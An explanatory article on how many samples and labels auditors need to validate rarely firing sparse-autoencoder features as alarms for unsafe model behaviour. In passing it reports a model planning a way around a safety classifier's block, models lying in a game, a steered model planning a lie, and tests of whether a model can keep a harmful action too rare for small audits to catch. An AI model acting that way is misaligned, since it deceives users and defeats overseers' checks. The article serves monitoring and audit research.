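# How much data it takes to validate rarely firing features in AI safety audits

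## What a rare feature is and what an audit asks of it

A rare feature is a pattern in a language model's internal activity that appears in very few of the texts the model processes, sometimes in fewer than one in a hundred thousand. Some of these features seem to track safety concerns, such as deception or the making of biological weapons. Auditors, who examine a model for dangerous abilities or conduct, would like to use them as alarms. They first need to know what activates a feature and how often it fails to activate when it should, but a rare feature gives them few examples to learn from. Doctors face a similar problem when they evaluate a screening test for a rare disease, and much of the vocabulary comes from medicine.

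### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, the activations, and passes it to the next layer. Interpreting this activity one artificial neuron at a time mostly fails because a single neuron often responds strongly to several concepts that look unrelated, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are weighted combinations of many activations, and call a direction a feature when they treat it as one unit of meaning. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a feature's activation must predict the concept and changing it must change the model's behaviour to match. The looser definition is more convenient for an audit because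 the auditors don't yet know whether the feature's label is correct.

The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features out of a very large stock. Its first half, the encoder, turns the activations x for one token into a strength f for each feature, nearly all of them zero. Its second half, the decoder, gives each feature a direction d and adds the pieces back together:

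x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + f₃(x)d₃ + …

where b is a constant. Training penalises the error in this reconstruction and also the total strength of the features in use, so the network learns to describe each token with few of them. A feature fires on a token when its strength is above zero, or above some threshold the researcher has chosen. It fires on a text if it fires anywhere in that text.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, and in each of them fewer than 300 features fired on an average token. Only about 12 million features in the largest SAE were alive, meaning that they fired at least once on a sample of 10 million tokens, so the average live feature fired on fewer than one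 token in 40,000. Firing rates vary widely in the SAEs that *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) covers, where some features fire on nearly every input and many hardly ever do. Widening an SAE lowers firing rates further. In *Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of SAEs for the open model Llama-3.1-8B, the wider and narrower SAEs both allow 50 features per token, so each feature in the wider ones fires less often on average.

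An SAE produces features as unlabeled directions, so researchers interpret each one by collecting the texts on which it fires most strongly and looking for what they have in common. Templeton and colleagues displayed examples from the top 20 texts for each feature they discussed. For one feature, these examples all mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, while the texts on which it fired more weakly also included mentions of other San Francisco landmarks. Because there are millions of features, a language model now usually reads the strongest examples and writes the label.

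Such a label is a guess from a small sample of the texts on which the feature fires most strongly. These may not resemble the texts on which it fires weakly, and the sample includes none on which it doesn't fire. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) gives the example of a feature whose top texts are all harmful requests. Collecting more texts on which it fires can't establish that it fires on every harmful request, as an auditor might hope it does.

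### Why an auditor would want one

Templeton and colleagues found features in Claude 3 Sonnet that seemed to represent treacherous turns, biding one's time and hiding strength, secrecy, and developing biological weapons. Some of these features also affected the model's behavior. When the researchers set the secrecy feature to five times its usual maximum, the model used its reasoning scratchpad to plan a lie to the user.

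Developers have since used such features. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its published account of how it tested the model, describes a session in which a safety classifier blocked the model from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The model agreed that the block was right and then planned a way around it. As it wrote out the plan, features related to evasion and secrecy fired. The text didn't mention concealment, so someone reading only the transcript could have missed what the features detected.

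Templeton and colleagues caution that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things, so a feature for lies does not show that the model lies. The feature may fire because the model is reading a spy novel. Anthropic ran into this problem with Mythos Preview, and its reviewers discarded groups of flagged transcripts in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing a character who embodied it.

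A feature can also fail to fire when the concept in its label is present. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) placed 38 models in a social deduction game where lying about one's allegiance was the easiest way to win, and every model lied at least once. Most SAE features with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" did not fire during most of the lies. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions fired reliably. The study ran just 2 to 30 trials per model, and the team calls the findings preliminary. Still, the result is what one would expect if the labels described texts about deception and the auditor wanted to catch a model deceiving. An auditor has to start by defining the concept precisely enough for a judge, either a person or another language model, to decide whether a given text contains it.

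### Why a feature fires so seldom

Sometimes the concept itself is rare in text. Templeton and colleagues counted how often the names of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods occurred in text resembling the SAE's training data, and checked which of them had their own feature. A concept had even odds of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. By that rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs an SAE with about a billion live features to reach even odds. Training is part of the reason. According to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), the same error produces a smaller correction for a rarer feature. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports an example from image models, in which the SAE learned no feature for purple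 underparts because so few bird photographs showed them. An auditor worried about an obscure pathogen may likewise find no feature to validate, even though the model can still represent the pathogen through several broader features at once.

In other cases, such as sabotage, the concept is common in text but the model rarely engages in the behavior. In its September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that one group of unwanted actions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Existing text is little help in these cases, because the auditor has to run the model and wait for the behavior to occur.

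A model might even keep its rate low on purpose, so that a harmful action never appears in a small test but happens a few times in a large deployment. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview for this ability by telling it to take a harmless action 1% of the time across 4,000 samples, which would be about 40 occurrences. The model did poorly, which is somewhat reassuring for now. It took the action 0 times when it had no source of randomness, 2 times when the prompt contained a random identifier, and 18 times when the prompt suggested a way to generate randomness.

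A feature can also be rare because it covers only a small part of its concept. The single "San Francisco" feature in Templeton and colleagues' smallest SAE split into two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes how a punctuation feature can split into separate features for commas, periods and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general. A feature labeled "deception" could similarly cover little besides marital infidelity in film dialogue. All its firings would look correct, even though it missed nearly all the deception the auditor cared about.

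An auditor cannot tell from the firing rate which of these explanations holds, or even whether the feature works. *Llama Scope* treats it as satisfactory if about 10% of features never fire in 100,000 tokens, a group that mixes extremely rare features with failures of training. Barez and colleagues mention 0.01% as a firing rate below which researchers may dismiss a feature as dead. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for producing text that makes a chosen feature fire, excludes features that fire less than 0.001% of the time. Tian and colleagues required 15 firing examples from 2 million tokens, and this filter and a second one together removed 79% of the features in their widest SAEs. These choices are sensible for the studies concerned, but they mean that much of what researchers have measured about features comes from the common ones.

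### The three audit questions

An auditor can ask three questions about a feature and the behaviour it seems to track: whether a firing means what the label claims, what the feature misses, and whether the behaviour can be ruled out. The first two can be answered with numbers, as in this hypothetical example. Suppose someone has 100 million snippets of text, each 128 tokens long, and knows whether the behaviour is present in each one.

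| | Concept present | Concept absent | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Feature fires | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Feature silent | 200 | 99,998,800 | 99,999,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | 100,000,000 |

Precision, which addresses the question about meaning, is the share of firing snippets that contain the concept. Here it is 800 out of 1,000, or 0.8. (Some interpretability papers call this specificity, which means something else in medicine.) Sensitivity, which addresses the question about misses, is the share of snippets containing the concept on which the feature fires. It is also 800 out of 1,000, or 0.8. The two are equal only because this feature fires as often as the concept occurs. A sliver feature that fired on 40 of the 1,000 concept snippets and on nothing else would have a precision of 1 and a sensitivity of 0.04.

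Two more quantities describe the setting. Prevalence is the share of all snippets that contain the concept, here 1 in 100,000. The false positive rate is the share of snippets without the concept on which the feature fires anyway: 200 out of 99,999,000, or about 2 in a million. The four are tied together:

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

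When prevalence is this low, even a tiny false positive rate can sharply reduce precision. If the rate rose from 2 to 20 in a million, the feature would fire wrongly on about 2,000 snippets instead of 200, and precision would fall from 0.8 to about 0.29. Overall accuracy would barely change, and it is useless as a measure here because a feature that never fired would be correct on about 99.999% of the snippets.

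Sensitivity is the harder of the two to measure. Templeton and colleagues had trouble measuring it rigorously, partly because it is hard to produce text about a concept in an unbiased way. Tian and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring only how often a feature fires on new texts written to resemble those that activate it most strongly. Even on this easier test, 82 of 1,347 features with clear interpretations fired half the time or less.

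No finite test can show that a model never does something, so an auditor trying to rule a behaviour out can at most give an upper bound on how often it occurs, with a stated confidence. Anthropic wrote that its monitoring had found no long-horizon strategic deception by Mythos 5.1. To turn that finding into a bound, an auditor needs to know how many completions the monitoring covered and how likely it was to catch a case that was there. That likelihood is the monitoring's sensitivity, so an auditor who relies on a feature to rule something out must first know how often the feature misses the behaviour.

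### Scanning is cheap and labelling is expensive

Finding where a feature fires takes one pass of the model and the encoder over the text. For the worked example, that means processing 12.8 billion tokens, which is a large job but an automatic one, and the same pass records the firings of every other feature in the SAE. Small scans are not enough. Tian and colleagues searched 2 million tokens, or about 15,600 snippets, and the feature in the worked table would be expected to fire 0.16 times in that many. Templeton and colleagues used a sample of 10 million tokens to define dead features, and the chance that this feature would never fire in a sample that size is slightly under 50%.

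Labeling takes far more effort than scanning, because a judge has to read each snippet and decide whether the concept is there. At a minute each, one person could label the 1,000 firing snippets in about 17 hours, but labeling all 100 million would take roughly 800 working years. Published work reflects this difference. Tian and colleagues scanned 2 million tokens and had people judge 102 examples. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic computed feature activations on sampled transcripts, had a language model sort the flagged ones into groups, and had people read only the most worrying groups.

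Measuring sensitivity takes far more reading than measuring precision. For precision, the scan yields 1,000 snippets where the feature fires, and the judge reads as many of them as the budget allows. For sensitivity, the 200 misses lie among 99,999,000 silent snippets, about one in every 500,000, and the feature's activity doesn't distinguish them from the rest. A language model can do the reading for much less money than a person, but even if it wrongly found the concept in just one silent snippet in 10,000, it would report about 10,000 false misses alongside the 200 real ones.

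## How many examples each question takes

An auditor doesn't know the counts in the worked table and has to estimate them from a sample. The sample size needed depends on the question. A hundred labels give a usable estimate of the feature's precision. Ruling out a one-in-a-million behaviour takes about 3 million trials, and finding what the feature misses can take millions of labels.

### Precision

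Suppose the auditor draws 100 of the firing snippets at random and the judge finds the concept in 80 of them. The estimated precision is 0.8, but another draw of 100 might have given 77 or 84. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the proportion and n is the number of labels. Here it is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval, meaning one from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples, extends about two standard errors each way, so it runs from roughly 72% to 88%. Halving the error takes four times as many labels. A standard error of 1 point would take 1,600 firings, which is more than this feature has in all 100 million snippets.

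The feature fires on one snippet in 100,000, so collecting 100 firings means scanning about 10 million snippets, or 1.28 billion tokens. A feature ten times rarer would require scanning 100 million snippets, but the judge would still read only 100, so rarity increases the compute needed to measure precision but not the amount of labeling. The 100 firings have to be drawn at random, because the strongest 100 would give the precision of the strongest firings, which is usually higher than the precision across all firings.

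This formula fails when the sample is small or the labels nearly all agree. If an auditor read only 15 firings, the minimum that Tian and colleagues required, and found the concept in 12, the interval would extend slightly above 100%. If all 15 contained it, the standard error would be zero, even though 15 labels can't establish that every firing contains the concept. In the position paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated many small evaluations and found that even with 100 examples, these 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed data, doesn't solve the problem. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) notes that resampling a set of zeros produces only zeros, so the interval has zero width.

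Exact intervals, which Clopper and Pearson introduced in 1934, avoid the problem by working directly from the binomial distribution. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gives the equations. If x of n labels are positive, the lower limit is the true proportion of positives at which x or more would turn up 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the proportion at which x or fewer would. The interval runs from 52% to 96% for 12 out of 15, from 78% to 100% for 15 out of 15, and from 71% to 87% for 80 out of 100.

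Bowyer and colleagues think exact intervals are wider than necessary and prefer Wilson's approximation, which gives 55% to 93% for 12 out of 15. Either interval is fine for a first look at a feature. For a safety claim, the exact interval seems better because it contains the true value at least 95% of the time, whatever that value is.

### Firings that come from the same document

These intervals all assume that each label is separate evidence. Firings often come several to a document, however. An article about a pathogen may set off the same feature in a dozen snippets, and if the feature's label is wrong for one of them, it is probably wrong for the rest. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

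effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of observations per group and ρ is the correlation between observations in the same group. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) uses this formula for texts grouped by author. Now suppose the 100 firings come from 10 documents, 10 from each, with a correlation of 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 100 labels carry the information of about 18 independent ones. The standard error on the precision rises from 4 points to more than 9.

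Corrections this large do occur. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, derives many questions from each of its rules, and the correlation between questions sharing a rule was about 0.9. With about 45 questions per rule, this reduced the effective sample to about 130, one fortieth of the actual number of questions, and increased the margin of error on a typical score from 1.2 to 7.5 points. *evalci* (2026) reports that Miller (2024) found standard errors can more than triple when they account for grouping, which is equivalent to losing about nine-tenths of the sample.

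Firings are usually spread unevenly across documents, which makes the loss worse. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* treats the average group size as a reasonable approximation of m. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, shows that the average understates the loss when the correlation is positive, and that m should be the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the total number of firings. If one document supplied 55 of the 100 firings and nine others supplied 5 each, m would be 32.5 instead of 10, and the 100 labels would be worth about 6 independent ones.

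The correlation also depends on the threshold. Noonan scored a collection of documents and found that the same 1,000 rows were worth about 217 independent observations for estimating the median score and about 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. High scores were less clustered within documents than middling ones. The opposite may well be true of a feature for an obscure topic, since a document that mentions the topic once will often mention it again. An auditor therefore has to measure the correlation at the threshold in use.

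With only ten documents, any estimate of ρ will be poor, and Bowyer and colleagues found that standard errors adjusted for grouping also gave unreliable intervals in small samples. Labeling one firing per document is simpler. It requires a longer scan, but scanning is easier than labeling.

### Ruling a behaviour out

An auditor who wants to rule something out hopes to see no events at all, and then the ordinary standard error is zero and useless. The calculation starts instead from the chance of a clean result. If a behaviour occurs with probability p in each independent trial, n trials will all be clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability drops to 5%:

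(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is a rounding of 2.996, the negative of the natural logarithm of 0.05. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented it to doctors in their 1983 article *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) applied it to reports of keyhole surgery in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a major vascular injury. Depending on the report, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100. The approximation is good even for small samples. At n = 20 it gives 15%, and the exact answer is 14%.

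*Scoring What Matters* gives a slightly higher figure for the same data, about 3.7/n, because it uses the upper end of a two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5% in each tail. An auditor bounding many behaviours at once also needs a higher figure. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, give a bound of ln(M/0.05)/n for M behaviours, or about 7.6/n for a hundred of them.

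The same equation also gives the chance that a test will show a behaviour at least once. For a 95% chance, an auditor needs about 3/p trials, where p is the rate of the behaviour. A one-in-a-million behaviour therefore takes about 3 million trials. One million trials would show it only 63% of the time, and 100,000 trials less than 10% of the time. Common behaviours take far fewer trials. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that 299 prompts are enough for a harm rate of 1%, so AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough to test for harms at that rate.

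The rule assumes that the auditor recognises every event that occurs. If the auditor relies on a feature with a sensitivity of 0.8, it detects only 80% of events, and the bound rises to 3/(0.8n), or 3.75/n. For the sliver feature described earlier, which had a sensitivity of 0.04, the bound rises to 75/n, so excluding a one-in-a-million behaviour would take 75 million snippets. False alarms matter much less here because the worked feature would fire wrongly only about six times in 3 million clean snippets, and a person can quickly read six snippets.

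This bound is also weaker when many snippets come from the same document. Three million snippets might come from 100,000 documents of 30 snippets each. If the concept appears in either every snippet of a document or none, the auditor has only 100,000 independent trials, and the bound rises from 1 in a million to 30 in a million.

A clean result is also weaker evidence than the 95% suggests when the alternative is a rate that is lower but not zero. Kaur measures evidence by how far a result should shift the odds between two hypotheses, one of which puts the harm rate at half the other. After 520 clean prompts, the hypothesis of 0.1% is 0.77 times as likely relative to 0.05% as it was before, which is hardly any change. The number of clean trials needed to cut the odds by a factor of K is roughly

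n ≈ ln K ÷ (p(1 − r))

where p is the higher rate and r is the ratio of the lower to the higher. Cutting the odds tenfold between one in a million and half that rate takes about 4.6 million clean trials. At a rate of 1%, by contrast, 458 are enough.

A single observed harm is more informative when the behaviour is rare. In a 520-prompt test of the same two hypotheses, Kaur finds that one harmful output carries more evidence than a clean result when the higher rate is below about 1.3 in 1,000, and about 266 times as much when it is one in 100,000. An auditor therefore learns very little from a clean result in a small test of a rare behaviour. Kaur argues that for the rarest harms developers should stop building larger benchmarks and look for procedures that separate safe from unsafe models more sharply. A hypothetical procedure that elicited the harm from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe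 ones would provide as much evidence in a single clean run as about 4,400 ordinary prompts would at a harm rate of 0.1%, but finding such a procedure is hard.

### Stopping early

The rule of three and the exact intervals hold only if the auditor chose the number of trials without looking at the results. Suppose a behaviour occurs at a rate of exactly one in a million completions and an auditor wants to certify that it is rarer than that. A fixed test of 3 million completions will wrongly pass the model 5% of the time. But suppose the auditor sees one event and, instead of failing the model, extends the test to 4.74 million completions, where one event gives the same upper bound. If a second event appears, the auditor extends the test again to 6.3 million. Each bound is correct for a test planned at that length, but the two extensions raise the chance of a wrong pass to about 9%, and two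 more raise it to about 12%.

Nazeri and colleagues show how much a result can depend on when sampling stops. They sampled responses to one prompt and plotted the exact interval as the samples accumulated. At the more random of two settings they got four harmful responses, and the interval's limits jumped. Someone free to choose when to stop could do so just before a jump and report the lower figure. Discarding a bad run and starting again has a similar effect. If every batch has a 5% chance of coming out clean by luck, the chance that at least one of 14 batches does is slightly over half.

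The simplest protection is to write down the number of trials before starting and report every run. An auditor who needs to check results along the way can use anytime-valid intervals, which are wider but remain valid whenever the auditor stops. Colombi and colleagues construct stopping rules with guarantees for the related problem of deciding when a sample has probably included every category above a chosen frequency.

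### What the auditor believed beforehand

The 95% in the rule of three describes how often the procedure gives a correct bound over many repetitions, not the chance that the rate is below 3/*n*. To calculate that chance, an auditor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible rates before the test, and updates it with the data. The usual choice is a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*, which carries about as much information as seeing *a* events in *a* + *b* trials. After *n* trials without an event, *b* becomes *b* + *n* and *a* stays the same.

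If the prior treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely (a = b = 1), the 95% bound is about 3/(n + 1), almost the same as the rule of three. The Jeffreys prior (a = b = 0.5), another standard choice for someone claiming no prior knowledge, gives about 1.9/n. After 3 million clean completions, the bound is 1 in a million with the uniform prior and 0.64 in a million with the Jeffreys prior. The choice would hardly matter if there were many events. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) argues that neither prior is reasonable for a rare event, because both give a 50% chance that the event happens more than half the time.

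Hanley and Lippman-Hand give an example in which 167 patients receive a new contrast agent for X-rays and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the rate of serious reactions. The old agent caused reactions in 0.15% of patients, and a prior centred on that figure lowers the bound to 0.11%, about sixteen times lower.

An auditor could do the same with an earlier version of a model. If that evidence were worth one event in a million completions, 3 million clean completions from the new version would give a bound of 0.75 in a million. But the dispute may be about whether the new model behaves like the old one, and a model that has learned to hide a behaviour would produce the same clean record. An auditor who uses such a prior should publish it and also report the bound without it.

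Using the upper bound as a cautious estimate can also make a real alarm easier to dismiss. An experimental screening programme had given about 13,000 newborns correct negative results before the daughter of one of the three statisticians became the first to test positive. The disorder affects one baby in 250,000. If the rule-of-three bound is used as the test's false positive rate, her chance of having the disorder is roughly 2%. Winkler and colleagues preferred the average of their updated distribution, 1 in 14,000, which gives about 5%. An auditor deciding whether to investigate a rare alarm faces the same calculation.

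### Estimating a rate and finding the misses

Sometimes an auditor needs an estimate of the rate itself, for example to compare two models. For a rare event, the standard error divided by the rate is approximately

relative error ≈ 1 ÷ √(np)

Since np is the expected number of events, the relative error depends only on how many events the auditor sees. It is about 32% with ten events and 10% with 100, so a relative error of 10% takes about 100/p trials, or 100 million for a one-in-a-million behaviour. The 95% interval would still extend about 20% each way, and narrowing it to 10% each way would take nearly four times as many trials.

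The formula applies to both the feature's firing rate and the concept's prevalence. Both are 1 in 100,000 in the worked table, so measuring either one takes 10 million snippets. For the firing rate, the computer counts the firings, and the same scan supplies the 100 firings that the judge reads for precision. For prevalence, the judge would have to label all 10 million snippets, which is about 80 years of work at a minute each.

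Measuring sensitivity directly has the same difficulty. If the auditor had 100 randomly chosen snippets containing the concept, the feature would fire on about 80 of them and the standard error would again be 4 points. Finding those 100 snippets by random reading would take 10 million labels. Writing or selecting them separately takes much less work, but the auditor then knows less about how well they represent naturally occurring cases.

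An auditor could instead read only the silent snippets and look for misses. If one in 500,000 of them is a miss, the auditor needs about 1.5 million labels for a 95% chance of finding even one, and about 50 million, half the corpus, to find 100.

Suppose an auditor spends a month reading 10,000 silent snippets and finds no misses. By the rule of three, up to 3 in 10,000 silent snippets could still contain the concept, or about 30,000 in the whole corpus. Since the feature caught 800 cases, the auditor can conclude only that its sensitivity is at least 2.6%, when the true figure is 80%. Showing that the feature catches at least half the cases would require reading about 375,000 silent snippets without finding a miss. That would take about three years, and the auditor would have a slightly less than even chance of success, because 0.75 misses would be expected. Random reading of silent text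 therefore can't establish a rare feature's sensitivity in a realistic amount of time. Reading more heavily where misses are likely can improve the odds considerably.

### Mistakes by the judge

Suppose the judge is a language model that wrongly finds the concept in 1% of the snippets that lack it. Over the corpus in the worked example, it would mislabel about a million snippets. At most 1,000 of its positives, or about 1 in 1,000, would be real. People checking every positive would have to read about a million snippets, roughly eight years of work, and they would still not see the cases the judge missed.

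When the judge's error rates are known, a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 can recover the true proportion. The share of snippets that a judge marks positive is a mixture of correct and mistaken verdicts:

share marked positive = sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

Here the sensitivity and the false positive rate are the judge's, not the feature's. Solving for prevalence gives

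prevalence = (share marked positive − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) adapt this to language-model judges. They estimate the judge's error rates from a calibration set that people have also labelled, and widen the confidence interval to allow for the uncertainty in those estimates.

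The correction works well on the firing snippets, where the concept is common. A judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% would mark 722 of the 1,000 firings as positive, 720 correctly and 2 by mistake. The raw precision of 0.722 is too low, and the formula corrects it to (0.722 − 0.01) ÷ 0.89 = 0.8.

On the whole corpus, the same judge would mark 1.00089% of snippets as positive. The correction subtracts the 1% false positive rate, which leaves 0.00089% from which to estimate the prevalence. If the calibration set put the false positive rate at 1.01% instead, the estimated prevalence would be about minus 1 in 10,000, which has the wrong sign and is ten times too large. To estimate this prevalence to within 10%, the auditor would have to know the false positive rate to within about 0.0001 percentage points. That would take about 10 billion labelled snippets without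 the concept, a thousand times as many labels as measuring the prevalence to the same precision with a perfect judge.

Medical surveys have this problem at much higher prevalence. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the validation study, in which one of only 32 people without HIV tested positive. A second false positive would have made the estimate negative. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) says that negative estimates are common with this method, and criticises the usual version for treating a test's error rates as known.

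The formula also becomes unreliable when the judge's sensitivity is close to its false positive rate, because the denominator is then near zero and small calibration errors cause large errors in the estimate. If the two rates are equal, the judge's verdicts provide no information about prevalence.

In practice, the calibration may not apply to the texts being audited. Lee and colleagues show that it carries over to a new set of texts if the judge's errors depend only on the true label. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tests whether that condition holds when a judge grades different models. On biology questions, the gap between one judge's sensitivity and its false positive rate was 0.09 for answers from one model and 0.38 for answers from another. In one comparison where the models shared a calibration, the correction favoured the wrong model with high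 confidence. A similar error could easily occur in an audit if someone calibrated the judge on blatant examples of deception and then used it to search silent snippets for subtle ones, so the calibration set has to come from the same kind of text as the search.

Asking the judge several times and taking a majority vote helps only if its mistakes differ from one attempt to the next. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the design effect to repeated verdicts. With a correlation of 0.5, five verdicts on the same snippet provide less information than two independent ones.

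### The sample sizes side by side

The table uses the worked feature, which fires on 1 snippet in 100,000, and a concept with the same prevalence. Except in the last two rows, it assumes independent observations and a judge who makes no mistakes.

| Question | Formula | Labels needed |
|---|---|---:|
| What is the precision, to a standard error of 4 points? | p(1 − p) ÷ 0.04² | 100, after scanning 10 million snippets |
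| How often does the feature fire, to within 10%? | 100 ÷ firing rate | None, after scanning 10 million snippets |
| Is a behaviour rarer than one in a million, at 95% confidence? | 3 ÷ rate, with no events seen | 3 million |
| How common is a one-in-a-million behaviour, to within 10%? | 100 ÷ rate | 100 million |
| How common is the concept, to within 10%? | 100 ÷ prevalence | 10 million |
| What does one missed case look like? | silent snippets ÷ misses | 500,000 on average; 1.5 million for a 95% chance |
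| What is the precision, if firings come 10 to a document with correlation 0.5? | 100 × (1 + 9 × 0.5) | 550, from 55 documents |
| How common is the concept, using a judge with a false positive rate f of 1%? | f(1 − f) ÷ (0.1 × prevalence)² | About 10 billion, for calibration |

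## What studies on ordinary text found

Most published tests of features use ordinary text, such as web pages and forum posts, in the proportions found in the corpus. The results therefore apply to that corpus without correction for how the examples were chosen. But a rare concept may hardly appear in the sample, or not at all.

### Strong firings and weak ones

Templeton and colleagues tested the precision of four features, labelled the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. They drew roughly 1,000 activations of each from the SAE's training data and asked Claude 3 Opus to rate from 0 to 3 how well the label fitted the text. A 0 meant the label was unrelated to the passage, a 1 that it was vaguely or distantly related, a 2 that it loosely fitted the activating text or was related to the words around it, and a 3 that it cleanly matched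 the text.

The strongest activations all matched their labels well, but weaker ones matched less well. The transit feature, for instance, fired weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. The researchers suggest several possible reasons. Activation strength might reflect the model's confidence that the concept is present, or the feature might respond weakly to related ideas. The SAE might also have separated the features imperfectly, or the label might be slightly wrong in a way that only shows at low strengths.

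Templeton and colleagues weren't very worried about weak activations, because strong ones affect the model's behaviour most. They had also seen that rounding weak activations down to zero can improve precision with little damage to the reconstruction. But an auditor who raises the threshold to exclude weak activations will miss more cases. Suppose 400 of the 800 correct firings in the worked table are weak, as are 150 of the 200 false ones. Ignoring weak firings would raise precision from 0.8 to 0.89 and cut sensitivity from 0.8 to 0.4. Precision and sensitivity are therefore only useful together if they are measured at the same threshold.

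A thousand independent labels are plenty for one feature, since at a precision of 0.8 the standard error would be 1.3 percentage points. The test's weakness is that the researchers picked four features with straightforward interpretations, which they warn don't represent the rest. In a separate test with the same rubric, randomly chosen features did significantly better than neurons, but neurons are a weak baseline.

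"Scaling Monosemanticity" reported only a basic check of sensitivity, in which the Golden Gate Bridge feature fired strongly on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. The paper predicted that features narrower than their labels would respond unreliably to text chosen to match the label, especially for abstract concepts.

### Searching ordinary text for missed cases

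Two months later, Nicholas Turner, Adam Jermyn and Joshua Batson, from the same team, tried to measure sensitivity properly. Their study appeared in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of preliminary notes that the company asks readers to treat like results shared at a lab meeting. They had a language model search ordinary text for a concept and then counted how often the feature fired on what it found. This way the model only has to recognise the concept, rather than invent examples that cover every way it might come up, in the right proportions.

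For each snippet, Claude wrote its reasoning and then rated the concept's relevance from 0 to 10, considering how often the text mentioned the concept and how central it was. The researchers first tried this on snippets where the feature fired. Different versions of Claude mostly agreed with one another and with human spot checks, although Claude 3 Haiku tended to give all-or-nothing ratings.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet then rated 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens for each of the four concepts. At a minute per snippet, a person would have needed about 15 months of full-time work for each concept. The researchers counted snippets rated 9 or 10 as relevant. They ran the model under study on each snippet within a longer context of 2,048 tokens. They counted a detection if the feature fired even weakly on any token in the snippet, which is a generous standard.

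Even so, the features failed to fire on most of the relevant snippets. The brain sciences feature missed a passage that Claude had rated 10, about the molecules that stop axons from growing through scar tissue. The transit feature missed a forum discussion of ring roads and tunnel-boring machines, and the tourism feature missed a description of Angkor Wat. The search found too few snippets about the Golden Gate Bridge to test that feature.

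The researchers then counted how many relevant snippets each feature in the dictionary fired on. The features they had highlighted ranked in the top 0.1% to 10%, well below the most sensitive feature. For brain sciences, the most sensitive feature seemed to respond to descriptions of experiments on human subjects, whether or not they concerned brains. For transit, the researchers couldn't tell what the most sensitive feature meant. The best result was for tourism, where a feature for the history of tourist attractions fired on every relevant snippet, but it missed some when the researchers lowered the cut-off from 9.

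That perfect score may be partly luck, because the feature ranked first among about a million on the same snippets that measured its sensitivity. Only a test on new snippets could show how much of it was luck. If, for example, 30 snippets had passed the cut-off, the rule of three means the feature could still miss up to 10% of such text.

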